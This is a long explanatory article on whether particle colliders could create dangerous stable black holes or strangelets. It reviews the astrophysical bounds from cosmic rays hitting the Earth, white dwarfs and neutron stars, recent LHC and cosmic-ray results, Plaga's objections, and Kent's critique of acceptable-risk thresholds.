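The predicted lifetime of a black hole depends on the model. *Quasi Stable Black Holes at the Large Hadron Collider* argued for a lifetime of around 10⁻²¹ seconds, the time light takes to travel several hundred femtometres. Even then, a black hole would disappear before it had crossed a hundredth of the width of an atom.

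### Black holes with a charge

Giddings and Mangano, the latter a co-author of CERN's 2008 safety review, then assumed for the sake of argument that all of this is wrong and that the black holes last forever. They asked whether evidence from cosmic rays would already show that such black holes are harmless.

A cosmic ray that makes a 14 TeV black hole gives it an energy of at least 10⁸ GeV, so the hole starts out at nearly the speed of light. To count as a trial, it has to stop inside the Earth or some other body. Most of these holes would be electrically charged, because the quarks that form them are. Charged particles lose energy in matter at a rate that depends on their charge and speed, not on what is inside them, so Giddings and Mangano could rescale the losses measured for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

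A hole with one unit of charge would at first lose several GeV per metre of rock, and about 1 GeV per metre once most of its energy was gone. A 14 TeV hole would need more than 10,000 kilometres for each stage, so the Earth, which is less than 13,000 kilometres across, is too small to stop it. A more careful estimate shows that the Earth can stop charged holes of up to about 7 TeV. The Sun's limit is well above 100 TeV, because its core is 27 times as dense as the Earth and much larger.

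Ellis and colleagues point out that if the LHC could make stable charged black holes, cosmic rays would have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun. The Earth and the Sun still exist, and other stars like the Sun would have trapped such black holes too, so the argument does not depend on our own survival.

### Black holes without a charge

A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through its gravity. It could slow down by deflecting or swallowing particles, but at first it would be so small that it would rarely meet any. Giddings and Mangano estimate that it would have to travel through roughly three million kilometres of rock to slow down. It would therefore pass through both the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is not evidence that neutral holes are harmless.

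If the LHC made black holes, most would escape the Earth, because the two quarks that collide seldom carry equal shares of their protons' momentum and a hole only has to exceed 11 kilometres per second to leave. But a few might be made nearly at rest and stay in the Earth, which leaves a gap in the argument from cosmic rays.

Only a black hole that is both neutral and stable falls into this gap. A black hole would normally start with a charge and lose it by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a very strong electric field creates pairs of particles and antiparticles out of empty space. The hole attracts the member of each pair with the opposite charge and repels the other. Hawking radiation, which would remove the hole's mass, relies on very similar quantum principles. It would therefore be strange for a black hole to lose its charge through pair creation but keep its mass.

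Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole sheds its charge through the Schwinger mechanism but emits no Hawking radiation. They did find one difference between the two processes that a sceptic could use. The Schwinger mechanism works in the electric field outside the horizon, whereas Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself, so some unknown fact about horizons might block only the radiation. Even a hole that started out neutral would need the Schwinger mechanism to stay neutral. Ellis and colleagues note that as it crossed the Earth, it would absorb protons more readily than the much lighter electrons and so build up a positive charge.

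### How a trapped black hole would grow

Even a neutral, stable black hole trapped in the Earth would matter only if it grew quickly. Giddings and Mangano calculated the fastest growth they could justify. A hole moving at speed v through matter of density ρ gains mass at the rate

dM/dt = πr²ρv,

where r is its capture radius, the distance within which it can pull matter in. This is much larger than the hole itself. In the early stages, the hole takes one atomic nucleus at a time. Electrical forces hold each nucleus in place like a spring, and the hole captures it only if gravity is stronger than the spring all the way in. For a newly made hole in a world of 11 dimensions, the capture radius would be about a third of the size of a proton, but several hundred times the hole's own radius. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the hole always moves at the Earth's escape velocity, swallows every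 captured nucleus whole, and sheds the charge immediately.

Once the capture radius exceeds the size of an atom, about 0.1 nanometres (billionths of a metre), many atoms fall in together and the surrounding matter behaves more like a fluid. Physicists call this process Bondi accretion. The material is compressed as it flows inwards, and its pressure resists, so the rate depends on the speed of sound, c_s. Where gravity follows its familiar law, the capture radius and the growth rate are

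r = GM / 2c_s² and dM/dt = πλρc_s r².

Here λ is a number between 4 and 18 that depends on how compressible the matter is, and Giddings and Mangano use 4. They also ignore the strength of rock, which would slow the flow. Radiation from the falling matter might slow it too, but they find no good evidence for this and do not assume it.

Because r is proportional to M, the growth rate is proportional to M². A hole that has doubled in mass needs half as long to double again, so the first few doublings take up nearly all the time. For the Earth, the whole process takes about 60 billion years divided by the starting radius in nanometres.

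### The crossover radius

That starting radius depends on the extra dimensions. The crossover radius is the distance above which gravity follows its familiar law. At shorter distances gravity is much stronger than that law predicts, so a hole's reach grows quickly until it equals the crossover radius. Beyond that, the hole pulls in matter only through ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for so small a mass. The smaller the crossover radius, the sooner growth stalls.

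The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller each has to be to dilute gravity by the right amount. The table gives the sizes for a fundamental scale of 1 TeV and counts time as a dimension. The crossover radius is five or six times the size of the extra dimensions, except in the warped case, where the figure is about the largest that experiments allowed in 2008.

| Total dimensions | Size of the extra dimensions | Crossover radius | Shortest growth time in the Earth |
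|---|---|---|---|
| 5, warped | About 0.02 mm | 0.2 mm | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| 6 | 0.5 mm | 2.5 mm | Tens of thousands of years |
| 7 | 4 nanometres | 20 nanometres | 6 to 80 billion years |
| 8 or more | 0.01 nanometres or less | 0.05 nanometres or less | About 100 billion years |

With eight or more dimensions, the crossover lies inside an atom. The hole would reach it within about five million years in eight dimensions, or five years in eleven, and then almost stop growing. Giddings and Mangano calculated the next step in two ways. They counted captured nuclei and found that the hole would take around 300 billion years to extend its reach to the size of an atom. They also treated the Earth as a fluid and found that the hole would then take a similar time to double in mass. They quote the rounder figure of 100 billion years. At that point the hole would weigh about 100,000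 tonnes and could release at most about 300 kilowatts, too little for anyone on the surface to notice.

The safety margin is smaller in seven dimensions. A black hole would take about 10,000 years to reach the size of an atom and about 200 million more to reach the size of the extra dimensions. It would then take around 3 billion years to pass through the crossover and another 3 billion to grow from there. The total is 6.4 billion years if the fundamental scale is 1 TeV, and it rises with the scale, to 65 billion years at 4 TeV. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so the margin at 1 TeV is small, and there would be none if the Earth's interior were much more compressible than Giddings and Mangano assumed.

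With six dimensions, a hole would need little more than an hour to reach the size of an atom, and could consume the Earth in about 60,000 years. That is a lower limit, since every assumption behind it favours fast growth, but it means that slow growth cannot guarantee safety in this case. The same is true of the warped case with five dimensions. (Five dimensions without warping would change gravity at distances where astronomers have already tested it.)

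Giddings and Mangano found that if the crossover radius is below 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any harm. If the radius is larger, neutral, stable black holes still have to be ruled out, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes.

### What the LHC has found

The LHC has not produced black holes at the rate of one a second, which physicists once thought possible. The CMS Collaboration searched its data from 2016 to 2018 for collisions that threw out at least four energetic particles or jets (narrow sprays of particles) in all directions, as an evaporating black hole would. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) reports no more of these collisions than ordinary physics predicts. This excludes black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending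 on the model. The collisions had a total energy of 13 TeV, so the search covered most of the mass range the machine could reach.

A black hole close to the fundamental scale might break up into two particles instead of evaporating gradually. *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026) reports the ATLAS Collaboration's search for such "quantum black holes" in data from 2022 to 2024. The LHC's energy had risen only from 13 to 13.6 TeV, but in these models that increase makes the heaviest holes up to ten times as common. ATLAS expected a signal mostly above 6 TeV, and its most energetic event had a mass of 5.5 TeV. ATLAS excluded quantum black holes lighter than 8.6 to 9.4 TeV for ordinary extra dimensions and lighter than 7.2 TeV for a warped one. *Search for high-mass resonances in photon-jet final states* (2026), which used older data and a different pair of decay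 products, set weaker limits of 7.5 and 5.3 TeV.

ATLAS assumed that quantum black holes start to form at the fundamental scale, so its limits also apply to that scale. Giddings and Mangano took three times the fundamental scale as a cautious minimum for the mass of an ordinary black hole. If the scale is above 7.2 TeV, that minimum is more than 21 TeV, and the LHC cannot make an ordinary black hole.

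These results make the scenario less likely, but they do not directly test the feared case of a stable black hole, because the searches were for particles produced when a black hole decays. CMS included a model in which the black hole evaporates down to a stable remnant, and its limits there were somewhat weaker because the remnant carries off part of the energy. If a neutral black hole never decayed, its only sign in the detector would be an imbalance in the momentum of the other particles from the collision.

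## Black holes caught in white dwarfs and neutron stars

A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth or the Sun without stopping, so Giddings and Mangano looked for denser targets. A white dwarf is the core left when a star like the Sun runs out of fuel. It has about the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth, and a cubic centimetre of its centre can weigh more than 10 tonnes. A neutron star forms when the core of a heavier star collapses. It has about one and a half times the Sun's mass but a radius of about 10 kilometres, and a cubic centimetre of it weighs more than 100 million tonnes.

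A black hole needs less distance to slow down in denser material. A rough estimate of that distance is three million kilometres in rock, about 1.5 kilometres at the centre of a white dwarf, and less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star. Neither the thin gas between the stars, where slow strangelets would come to rest, nor the galaxy's magnetic field could hold a neutral black hole, so it would leave the galaxy.

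### Fast growth in the Earth, slow growth in the star

Nobody can calculate exactly how fast a trapped black hole would grow, so Giddings and Mangano compared their fastest estimate for the Earth with the slowest they could justify for the star. For example, nobody knows how a hole's reach would increase near the crossover radius, so they assumed the largest possible reach during that stage in the Earth and the smallest in a white dwarf.

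If, even on these assumptions, every black hole able to consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would consume a white dwarf much sooner, then the existence of old white dwarfs shows that there are no such black holes. Survivorship bias does not distort this evidence, because we would survive the loss of a distant white dwarf. In *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, a commentary published on the same day as the paper, Peskin (2008) compared these stars to canaries in a coal mine and stressed that no actual theory predicts a dangerous black hole. The worry depends on several guesses about how present theories might be wrong.

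### Stopping in a white dwarf

A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would typically start with up to 45,000 times its rest energy. It would lose momentum to each quark it deflected, and each quark it swallowed would slow it by adding mass but no momentum. Giddings and Mangano ignored the deflections and assumed that the hole keeps all the energy of whatever it swallows, because both assumptions lengthen the distance it needs to slow down. To stay in the star, it has to slow to about 2% of the speed of light. By then its mass could reach 30 million TeV, less than a trillionth of a gram.

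Whether a star stops a black hole depends on how much material lies in the hole's path. A column one centimetre square through the centre of the Earth, from one side to the other, contains about 11,000 tonnes of material. A column of the same width through the centre of a white dwarf contains 13 billion tonnes if the star has the Sun's mass, 21 billion at 1.1 solar masses and 38 billion at 1.2.

| Total dimensions | Column needed to stop a 14 TeV hole (billion tonnes per cm²) | White dwarf that can stop it | Longest time to consume the star |
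|---|---|---|---|
| 5, warped | 0.7 | 1 solar mass | Tens of years |
| 6 | 6.5 | 1 solar mass | A few thousand years |
| 7 | 20 | 1.1 solar masses | About 80 million years |
| 8 | 40 | None | Not applicable |

The column of material needed to stop a black hole increases with the number of dimensions, because the hole's radius then grows more slowly as it gains mass. White dwarfs cannot stop the heaviest holes if there are eight or more dimensions, but those holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. In seven dimensions, the holes that come closest to being dangerous have masses of only a few TeV. A white dwarf with the Sun's mass has about seven times the material needed to stop even a 7 TeV hole.

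### Which cosmic rays reach the surface

A white dwarf's magnetic field hardly deflects such energetic cosmic rays, but it does rob them of energy. A charged particle gives off radiation when its path bends, and the more energy it has, the faster it loses it. A ray that starts with energy E reaches the surface with

E_surface = E × E_max / (E + E_max),

so it never arrives with more than E_max, however energetic it was at the start. For a proton that crosses the field at right angles near a typical white dwarf,

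E_max ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ eV × (10⁶ gauss / B)²,

where B is the strength of the field at the star's magnetic poles. The strongest bounds use rays of up to about 10²⁰ eV, so the field has to be weaker than a few hundred thousand gauss.

Giddings and Mangano then calculated how many 14 TeV black holes cosmic rays would make on such a star. If every ray were a proton, the rays would make between 2 and 10 million black holes per million years, depending on the number of dimensions. If every ray were an iron nucleus, they would make between 7,000 and 38,000.

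Some of these holes would cross only the edge of the star and escape. In seven dimensions, a hole has to cross at least 80% of the full column to be stopped, and only about 2% of the cosmic rays are aimed well enough for that. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron, the star would still collect more than 5,000 holes in ten million years. The stopping calculation covers only holes below a certain speed, about a third of those that iron would make. That leaves more than 2,000, and one would be enough to destroy the star.

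The argument therefore needs white dwarfs that are heavy, weakly magnetic and old. Giddings and Mangano list eight. WD2159-754 has 1.17 times the Sun's mass, a field below 30,000 gauss and an age of about 2.5 billion years. They note that another method had produced a lower mass estimate, and that astronomers were measuring the star's distance to settle the question. The bound doesn't depend on this star, because WD1236-495 has 1.1 solar masses, an equally weak field and an age of at least a billion years, and two slightly lighter stars on the list are about 1.5 billion years old.

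The magnetic field matters less if the black holes form before they reach the star. About one cosmic-ray nucleon in 7,000 hits an atom of interstellar gas on its way, and a neutral hole made there would continue straight through the field. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron, a white dwarf would receive about one 14 TeV hole per million years. Sirius B, a white dwarf with the Sun's mass, is about 120 million years old, so by this estimate it should have been destroyed long ago if such holes existed in five or six dimensions. Giddings and Mangano describe the estimate as an indication, not a full study.

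### Why the two arguments overlap

Matter in a white dwarf is millions of times denser than rock but also resists compression more strongly. Overall, a black hole of the same reach grows about 19,000 times as fast there as in the Earth. At a crossover radius of 20 nanometres, for example, the last stage of growth would take about 3 billion years in the Earth and 160,000 years in a white dwarf.

If the crossover radius is below 20 nanometres, black holes would grow too slowly in the Earth to matter. White dwarfs rule out stable, neutral holes with a crossover radius above about 1.5 nanometres, because such a hole would consume the star within about 5 million years. An assumption about growth that Giddings and Mangano call unrealistic raises this limit only to 3 nanometres. Both arguments apply between 3 and 20 nanometres, so a moderate error in either one would not leave any radius uncovered.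 This overlap is especially useful in seven dimensions, where the Earth's safety margin is small.

The comparison assumes that radiation would not slow the hole's growth too much. If matter falling into the hole gave off enough radiation to push back the matter behind it, the hole would grow more slowly, and an old white dwarf could have a hole inside it. The Eddington limit is the point at which this outward push balances gravity. Giddings and Mangano found that the pressure of light inside a white dwarf is only about a millionth of the pressure of its matter, far too little to hold back the infalling matter. They add that if such a limit did apply, it would be even more likely to apply in the Earth, and that many holes radiating at the limit would visibly change how white dwarfs cool.

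### Neutron stars and their companions

Neutron stars can stop every kind of black hole considered here, including those in eight or more dimensions. A hole would sink through the crust within seconds and consume the star in at most about ten million years, yet known neutron stars are more than a billion years old. But their magnetic fields, which are at least 10⁸ gauss, limit protons crossing the field at right angles to about 2 × 10¹⁷ eV on arrival, barely enough to match the LHC's collision energy. Making 14 TeV holes at a useful rate requires cosmic rays of around 5 × 10¹⁸ eV. Rays can reach the star with that much energy only near its magnetic poles, which reduces their number about a thousandfold.

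Many neutron stars orbit so close to another star that they pull gas from it. Some of the cosmic rays heading for the neutron star hit this companion first, and any neutral black holes they make there fly on to the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. A companion that fills 0.2% of the neutron star's sky for a billion years supplies as many black holes as two million years of bombardment from every direction. That is the least favourable of the well-studied systems, but neutron stars with a red giant companion can reach the equivalent of 30 million years.

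If all the cosmic rays were protons, each million years of full bombardment would deliver from 54 black holes of 14 TeV in eight dimensions to 118 in eleven. If only 10% were protons, the least favourable system would still have received about 11 on average in eight dimensions. The chance of it receiving none would be e⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 60,000.

The field would not affect high-energy neutrinos, because they have no charge. They are also much better than protons at making black holes. A neutrino can put all its energy into a collision, whereas a proton's energy is divided among its quarks, and most collisions between nucleons produce ordinary particles instead of black holes. Physicists expected such neutrinos because the most energetic protons collide with the faint radiation that fills the universe, producing particles that decay into neutrinos.

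Giddings and Mangano assumed a neutrino flux at the low end of the predictions for cosmic-ray sources that emit only iron. They calculated that neutrinos would still produce between 4,500 and 62,000 black holes of 14 TeV on each neutron star every million years. They did not rely fully on this result, because in 2008 nobody had detected a neutrino of the required energy. Also, in some unusual theories, neutrinos and quarks occupy different places in the extra dimensions and would rarely meet.

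### What detectors have found since 2008

The highest-energy cosmic rays appear to contain fewer protons than Giddings and Mangano expected, which is less favourable for the bound from neutron stars. They thought that protons probably became common at these energies and that better data would strengthen the bound. The Pierre Auger Observatory has since measured the depth in the atmosphere at which particle showers reach their maximum. At the same energy, heavier nuclei produce showers with a shallower maximum. *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (Pierre Auger Collaboration, 2026) uses 17 years of data and reports strong evidence against the old assumption that these rays are mostly protons. Above about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ eV, the average nucleus becomes steadily heavier. *Measurement and Interpretation of UHECR Mass Composition at the Pierre Auger Observatory* (Mayotte, 2025)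 reports that several kinds of measurement agree on this.

The bound from white dwarfs still holds after this result because it applies even if every ray is iron. The bound from companion stars is weaker than it seemed because it depended on plenty of protons, which can no longer be assumed. Above 5 × 10¹⁸ eV, Auger has only upper limits on the share of protons, and *Exploring memory-burdened primordial black holes with ultra-high-energy cosmic-rays* (2026) takes 10% as a ceiling. If every ray were iron, scaling the white dwarf rates down to a neutron star would give only about 0.13 holes of 14 TeV per million years in seven dimensions. Only the most favourable systems, with 30 million years of exposure, would have received several. The true number is higher because the real mixture also contains nuclei of intermediate mass.

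The evidence on neutrinos has improved, though it rests on a single event. In February 2023 KM3NeT, a detector under construction on the floor of the Mediterranean, recorded a neutrino with an estimated energy of 220 PeV, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ eV. *Extreme High-Energy Neutrinos* (2025) describes it as probably the most energetic neutrino ever detected. A collision between a neutrino of that energy and a proton has about 20 TeV available, more than a collision at the LHC.

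How common such neutrinos are is less clear. IceCube, a larger detector in the Antarctic ice, and the Auger observatory have searched for longer and found none in this energy range. If the flux is estimated from KM3NeT's event alone, IceCube should have seen about 75. A joint fit to all three detectors gives a much lower flux, but the expected number of events in KM3NeT is then only 0.013. *A search for extremely-high-energy neutrinos with IceCube* (2025) puts the chance of one event in KM3NeT and none in the other two at about 0.35%. *KM3-230213A* (2026) suggests that the neutrino may have come from a brief outburst, in which case a steady flux is the wrong model.

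Even the lower flux is more than the argument needs. *KM3-230213A and potential astrophysical sources* (2026) gives it as 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ GeV per square centimetre, per second and per unit of solid angle, for each of the three types of neutrino. Giddings and Mangano had assumed 10⁻¹¹ in the same units, about 75 times less. At their assumed rate, a billion-year-old neutron star would have collected more than four million black holes, so the argument would hold even if the true flux were a hundred thousand times lower than they assumed. But it does need firm evidence that neutrinos of several hundred PeV exist, and one event in conflict with two other detectors falls a little short of that.

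### Plaga's objection

In CERN's safety review, Ellis and colleagues relied on the result from dense stars. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) counted around 30 steps in the argument. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga made the most detailed challenge to it in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He accepted the calculations but questioned two of the assumptions behind them.

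Plaga pointed out that Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that radiate as Hawking predicted and black holes that do not radiate at all. A 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms allows an intermediate case, in which a small hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows. In Plaga's example, a hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about a kilogram within milliseconds. Its radiation then becomes strong enough to hold back the surrounding matter, so it stops growing and turns everything it swallows into radiation. It would give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior. Near the surface, this would be like a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second.

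A similar black hole inside a white dwarf would do no visible damage. It would add less than a millionth of the Sun's brightness to the white dwarf's light and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. White dwarfs would survive even if Plaga's example were possible, so their survival is not evidence against it.

In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, their reply to Plaga, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated that a hole of the size in his example would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than he claimed. A black hole's temperature depends on its radius, and they argued that Plaga had used the relation between mass and radius from ordinary gravity, which makes the hole far too small and therefore far too hot. His supposedly weakened radiation would be far stronger than Hawking's formula allows.

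Plaga replied in a later version of his paper that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula throughout, and had used the ordinary formula only to set the strength of theirs at one mass. But ordinary gravity still does not describe the hole at that mass, and he had written himself that it was unclear whether the ordinary formula applied there. Radiated power depends on the fourth power of temperature, so his hole would have to be about half a million times as hot as Hawking's theory predicts for a hole of its size. Giddings and Mangano seem to have the stronger argument.

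The originators of the model also disagreed with him. Plaga reports that Casadio, Fabi and Harms found, in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), that the holes would decay before they could grow if a critical mass in the theory was below about 10 tonnes. They considered larger values physically unreasonable. Plaga replied that experiments still allowed extra dimensions curved on a scale of 15 to 44 micrometres, which would put the critical mass above that limit.

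His other argument, which is simpler and harder to dismiss, concerns the minimum black hole mass that Giddings and Mangano assumed. They set it at three times the fundamental scale because the theory of black holes becomes unreliable for lighter ones. Plaga objected that lighter holes might still form, and that if they interacted with matter more weakly than the theory predicts, they might pass through white dwarfs as well. In six dimensions, he wrote, the white dwarf argument could fail if the interaction were weaker by less than a factor of ten. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the attempts to stop the LHC in court, his point is that the assumption may be good for planning research but unsuitable for assessing the risk of a disaster.

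The published reply did not address this argument. Neutron stars offer an answer, because a column through one weighs about 100 trillion tonnes per square centimetre, some 15,000 times what is needed to stop a 14 TeV hole in six dimensions. To escape, a hole would have to interact thousands of times more weakly than expected. However, this answer depends on enough neutral holes reaching neutron stars, and therefore on the data about protons and neutrinos.

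### A 100 TeV collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match that, and Auger finds that the average nucleus becomes heavier around this energy. An iron nucleus would need about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, beyond the end of the measured spectrum. Cosmic rays therefore provide much less evidence about this collider's safety than about the LHC's. Peskin warned in 2008 that there is little experience of cosmic-ray collisions above 100 TeV, and that physicists would have to do more to explain the case for such machines to the public.

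Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for a 100 TeV collider. They focused on six dimensions because black holes would grow too slowly inside the Earth in seven or more, and the five-dimensional case requires very finely tuned warping. They assumed that the minimum mass of a black hole is five times the fundamental scale.

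White dwarfs rule out stable black holes that keep an electric charge, because they would stop all of them, whatever their energy. If every cosmic ray were a proton, a white dwarf would have caught at least 66,000 such black holes in a billion years, for any fundamental scale at which the collider could make them. The argument therefore works even if only about one cosmic ray in 66,000 between 5 × 10¹⁸ and 5 × 10¹⁹ eV is a proton. Auger's upper limits allow a much larger fraction.

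For neutral holes, white dwarfs exclude only fundamental scales below 7.3 TeV. At a higher scale, gravity is weaker, the holes are smaller, and most of those made by cosmic rays would pass through the star. Better data on cosmic rays would hardly help, since the limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV even if they were all protons. Neutron stars would stop the holes, but too few would reach them. Sokolov and Pshirkov counted the black holes that cosmic rays would have made by hitting matter anywhere in the universe since it was about half its present age. They excluded scales up to 4.1 TeV if 10% of cosmic rays are protons, and up to 5.4 TeV if all of them are.

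The collider could make black holes if the scale is below about 14 TeV, which leaves a gap from 7.3 to 14 TeV. ATLAS's recent limits cover the lower part of this gap, but only for black holes that decay. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested that old neutron stars in the dense gas clouds near the centre of our galaxy could narrow the gap, if astronomers found any. Detecting neutrinos above 100 PeV was another possibility. KM3NeT has detected one, but its energy was too low to close the gap. At a scale of 7.3 TeV, the lightest black hole would have a mass of about 36 TeV, and a neutrino would need at least 700 PeV to make one, three times the energy of the neutrino KM3NeT detected.

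No later study seems to have closed this gap for the Future Circular Collider, and within it the case for safety rests mainly on theory. Sokolov and Pshirkov argue that even if the smallest holes did not radiate, a growing hole would soon be heavy enough for Hawking's calculation to apply, and would then evaporate faster than it could grow. If that were wrong too, by their formulas a hole at a scale of 7.3 TeV would take at least a few million years to consume the Earth.

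## How small a risk the bounds establish

The survival of the Moon and the stars puts an upper bound on the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC. The bound ranges from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Either figure would be reassuring for an ordinary accident, but this one would kill everyone, and nobody had settled beforehand how unlikely it had to be before the collider could run. Kent (2003) examined this question in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* and found most of the bounds far too weak.

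### Expected deaths

Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, which was then about six billion. The product is the expected number of deaths, meaning the average toll over many repetitions of the same gamble. For the main bound from supernovae it is

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120,

and for the weakest bound from the Moon it is 60,000. The table includes the other strangelet bounds for RHIC.

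| Source of the bound | Bound on the risk over RHIC's life | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, gold on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

For lead collisions at the LHC, the strictest version of the supernova argument bounds the risk of catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000, or six million expected deaths. Kent set that bound aside because Dar and colleagues considered it inadequate.

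Most people ignore a 2-in-100-million risk of death, which is roughly an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Kent uses two ordinary principles of risk analysis to defend multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. The first is that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, because people generally dislike gambles. The second is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together, they imply that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120.

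He then asked what would have happened if RHIC had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation hazard. He thought it clear that no government would have approved it, and guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. For the risk to be negligible, the expected number of deaths would have to be well below one, which requires a bound on the probability of catastrophe well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the most favourable lunar bound comes close, and it is still equivalent to a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

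### A threshold from radiation policy

Kent also looked for a threshold that society already applied. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The rule protects the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them. If a 10⁻⁶ risk of killing about five people is the most that policy allows, the equivalent for six billion people is

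10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The main supernova bound, spread over RHIC's planned ten years, comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is two million times the acceptable risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The best lunar bound is 2,000 times the acceptable risk.

This calculation counts only people alive today. Kent supposed that ten billion people, each living a hundred years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the present population, and lowers the threshold to 10⁻²² a year. He admitted that counting future lives is controversial, since it is unclear who suffers the loss if those people never exist. He pointed out that the radiation rules protect future generations as much as the living. But those rules protect people who will exist anyway, so they don't settle whether preventing someone's existence is a harm.

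For vacuum decay, the natural bounds fall below both thresholds. Even if only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ over RHIC's life. For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues quoted one figure low enough to meet the first threshold, 10⁻²¹ over RHIC's life, but they obtained it by including iron and lower energies in the supernova argument. Arthur Compton had reportedly set a much looser limit, three in a million, on the chance that the first atomic bombs would set off a global catastrophe.

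### What the Moon's survival rules out

In July 2015, after the law professor Eric Johnson queried his figures, Kent added a note explaining why the lunar bounds are weaker than they look. Jaffe and colleagues had in effect set their bound at the probability per collision that would have given the Moon an average of one dangerous strangelet over its history. If the average is one, the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The Moon would therefore have had a better than one-in-three chance of surviving a risk as large as the bound, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

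The Moon's survival is much better evidence against risks somewhat larger than the stated bound. If the risk were ten times the bound, the Moon would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. The bound therefore needs only a modest correction, a factor of 3, to reach 95% confidence. That correction makes the result less reassuring, raising the weakest lunar bound from 60,000 expected deaths to 180,000.

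### How the panel revised its report

The RHIC panel was more confident in the first version of its report, from 1999, than in the published one. For two of the lunar cases, iron at RHIC's energy and gold at the AGS's, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the evidence left "a comfortable margin of error". By their figures at the time, the evidence allowed a risk of 10⁻⁴ in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the second, or 600,000 and 120,000 expected deaths.

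They also described the supernova limit as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The value they meant was a chance of 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision, at which RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet during its life. Its chance of making at least one would then be 63%, which is not safe. The claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years contains the same mistake.

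Kent later suggested how such a mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, the Moon would have acquired at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000). The Moon's survival therefore seems to exclude any risk worth worrying about. But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the risk, so if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have acquired only one strangelet on average, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹ again.

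The panel revised the report after Kent's criticisms. It tightened the bound by a factor of ten by allowing for strangelets that would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. It also dropped the remark about a comfortable margin, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and relied more on theory. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response but was troubled by the politics. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003, and he knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation.

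### Replies to the critique

Many physicists thought such calculations were irrelevant. One at Harvard told The Harvard Crimson, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, that the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". Kent did not dispute that this might be true. A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and he wrote that if current theory is correct, the risk is precisely zero. But he asked what the bounds could establish without relying on theory. By his proposed test, a bound alone is not enough if you would refuse to run the experiment knowing that the risk equalled the bound.

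By that standard, theory has to supply the rest of the reassurance. Kent accepted that theory and evidence might be enough together even if neither was enough alone, but he knew of no one who had published that argument.

Álvaro De Rújula, a co-author of the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The product would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but Kent uses it only to judge whether a bound is low enough. It is hard to see how anyone could judge that without considering what is at stake.

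Some of the people who advised Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid impact. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so asteroids pose an extinction risk of perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than that. The best lunar bound passes easily, the main supernova bound misses by a factor of two, and the weakest lunar bound misses by a factor of a thousand. Kent was not persuaded by the test, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable.

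He conceded more about benefits. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. This could justify taking a risk, but it would not make the risk negligible, as the public had heard it was.

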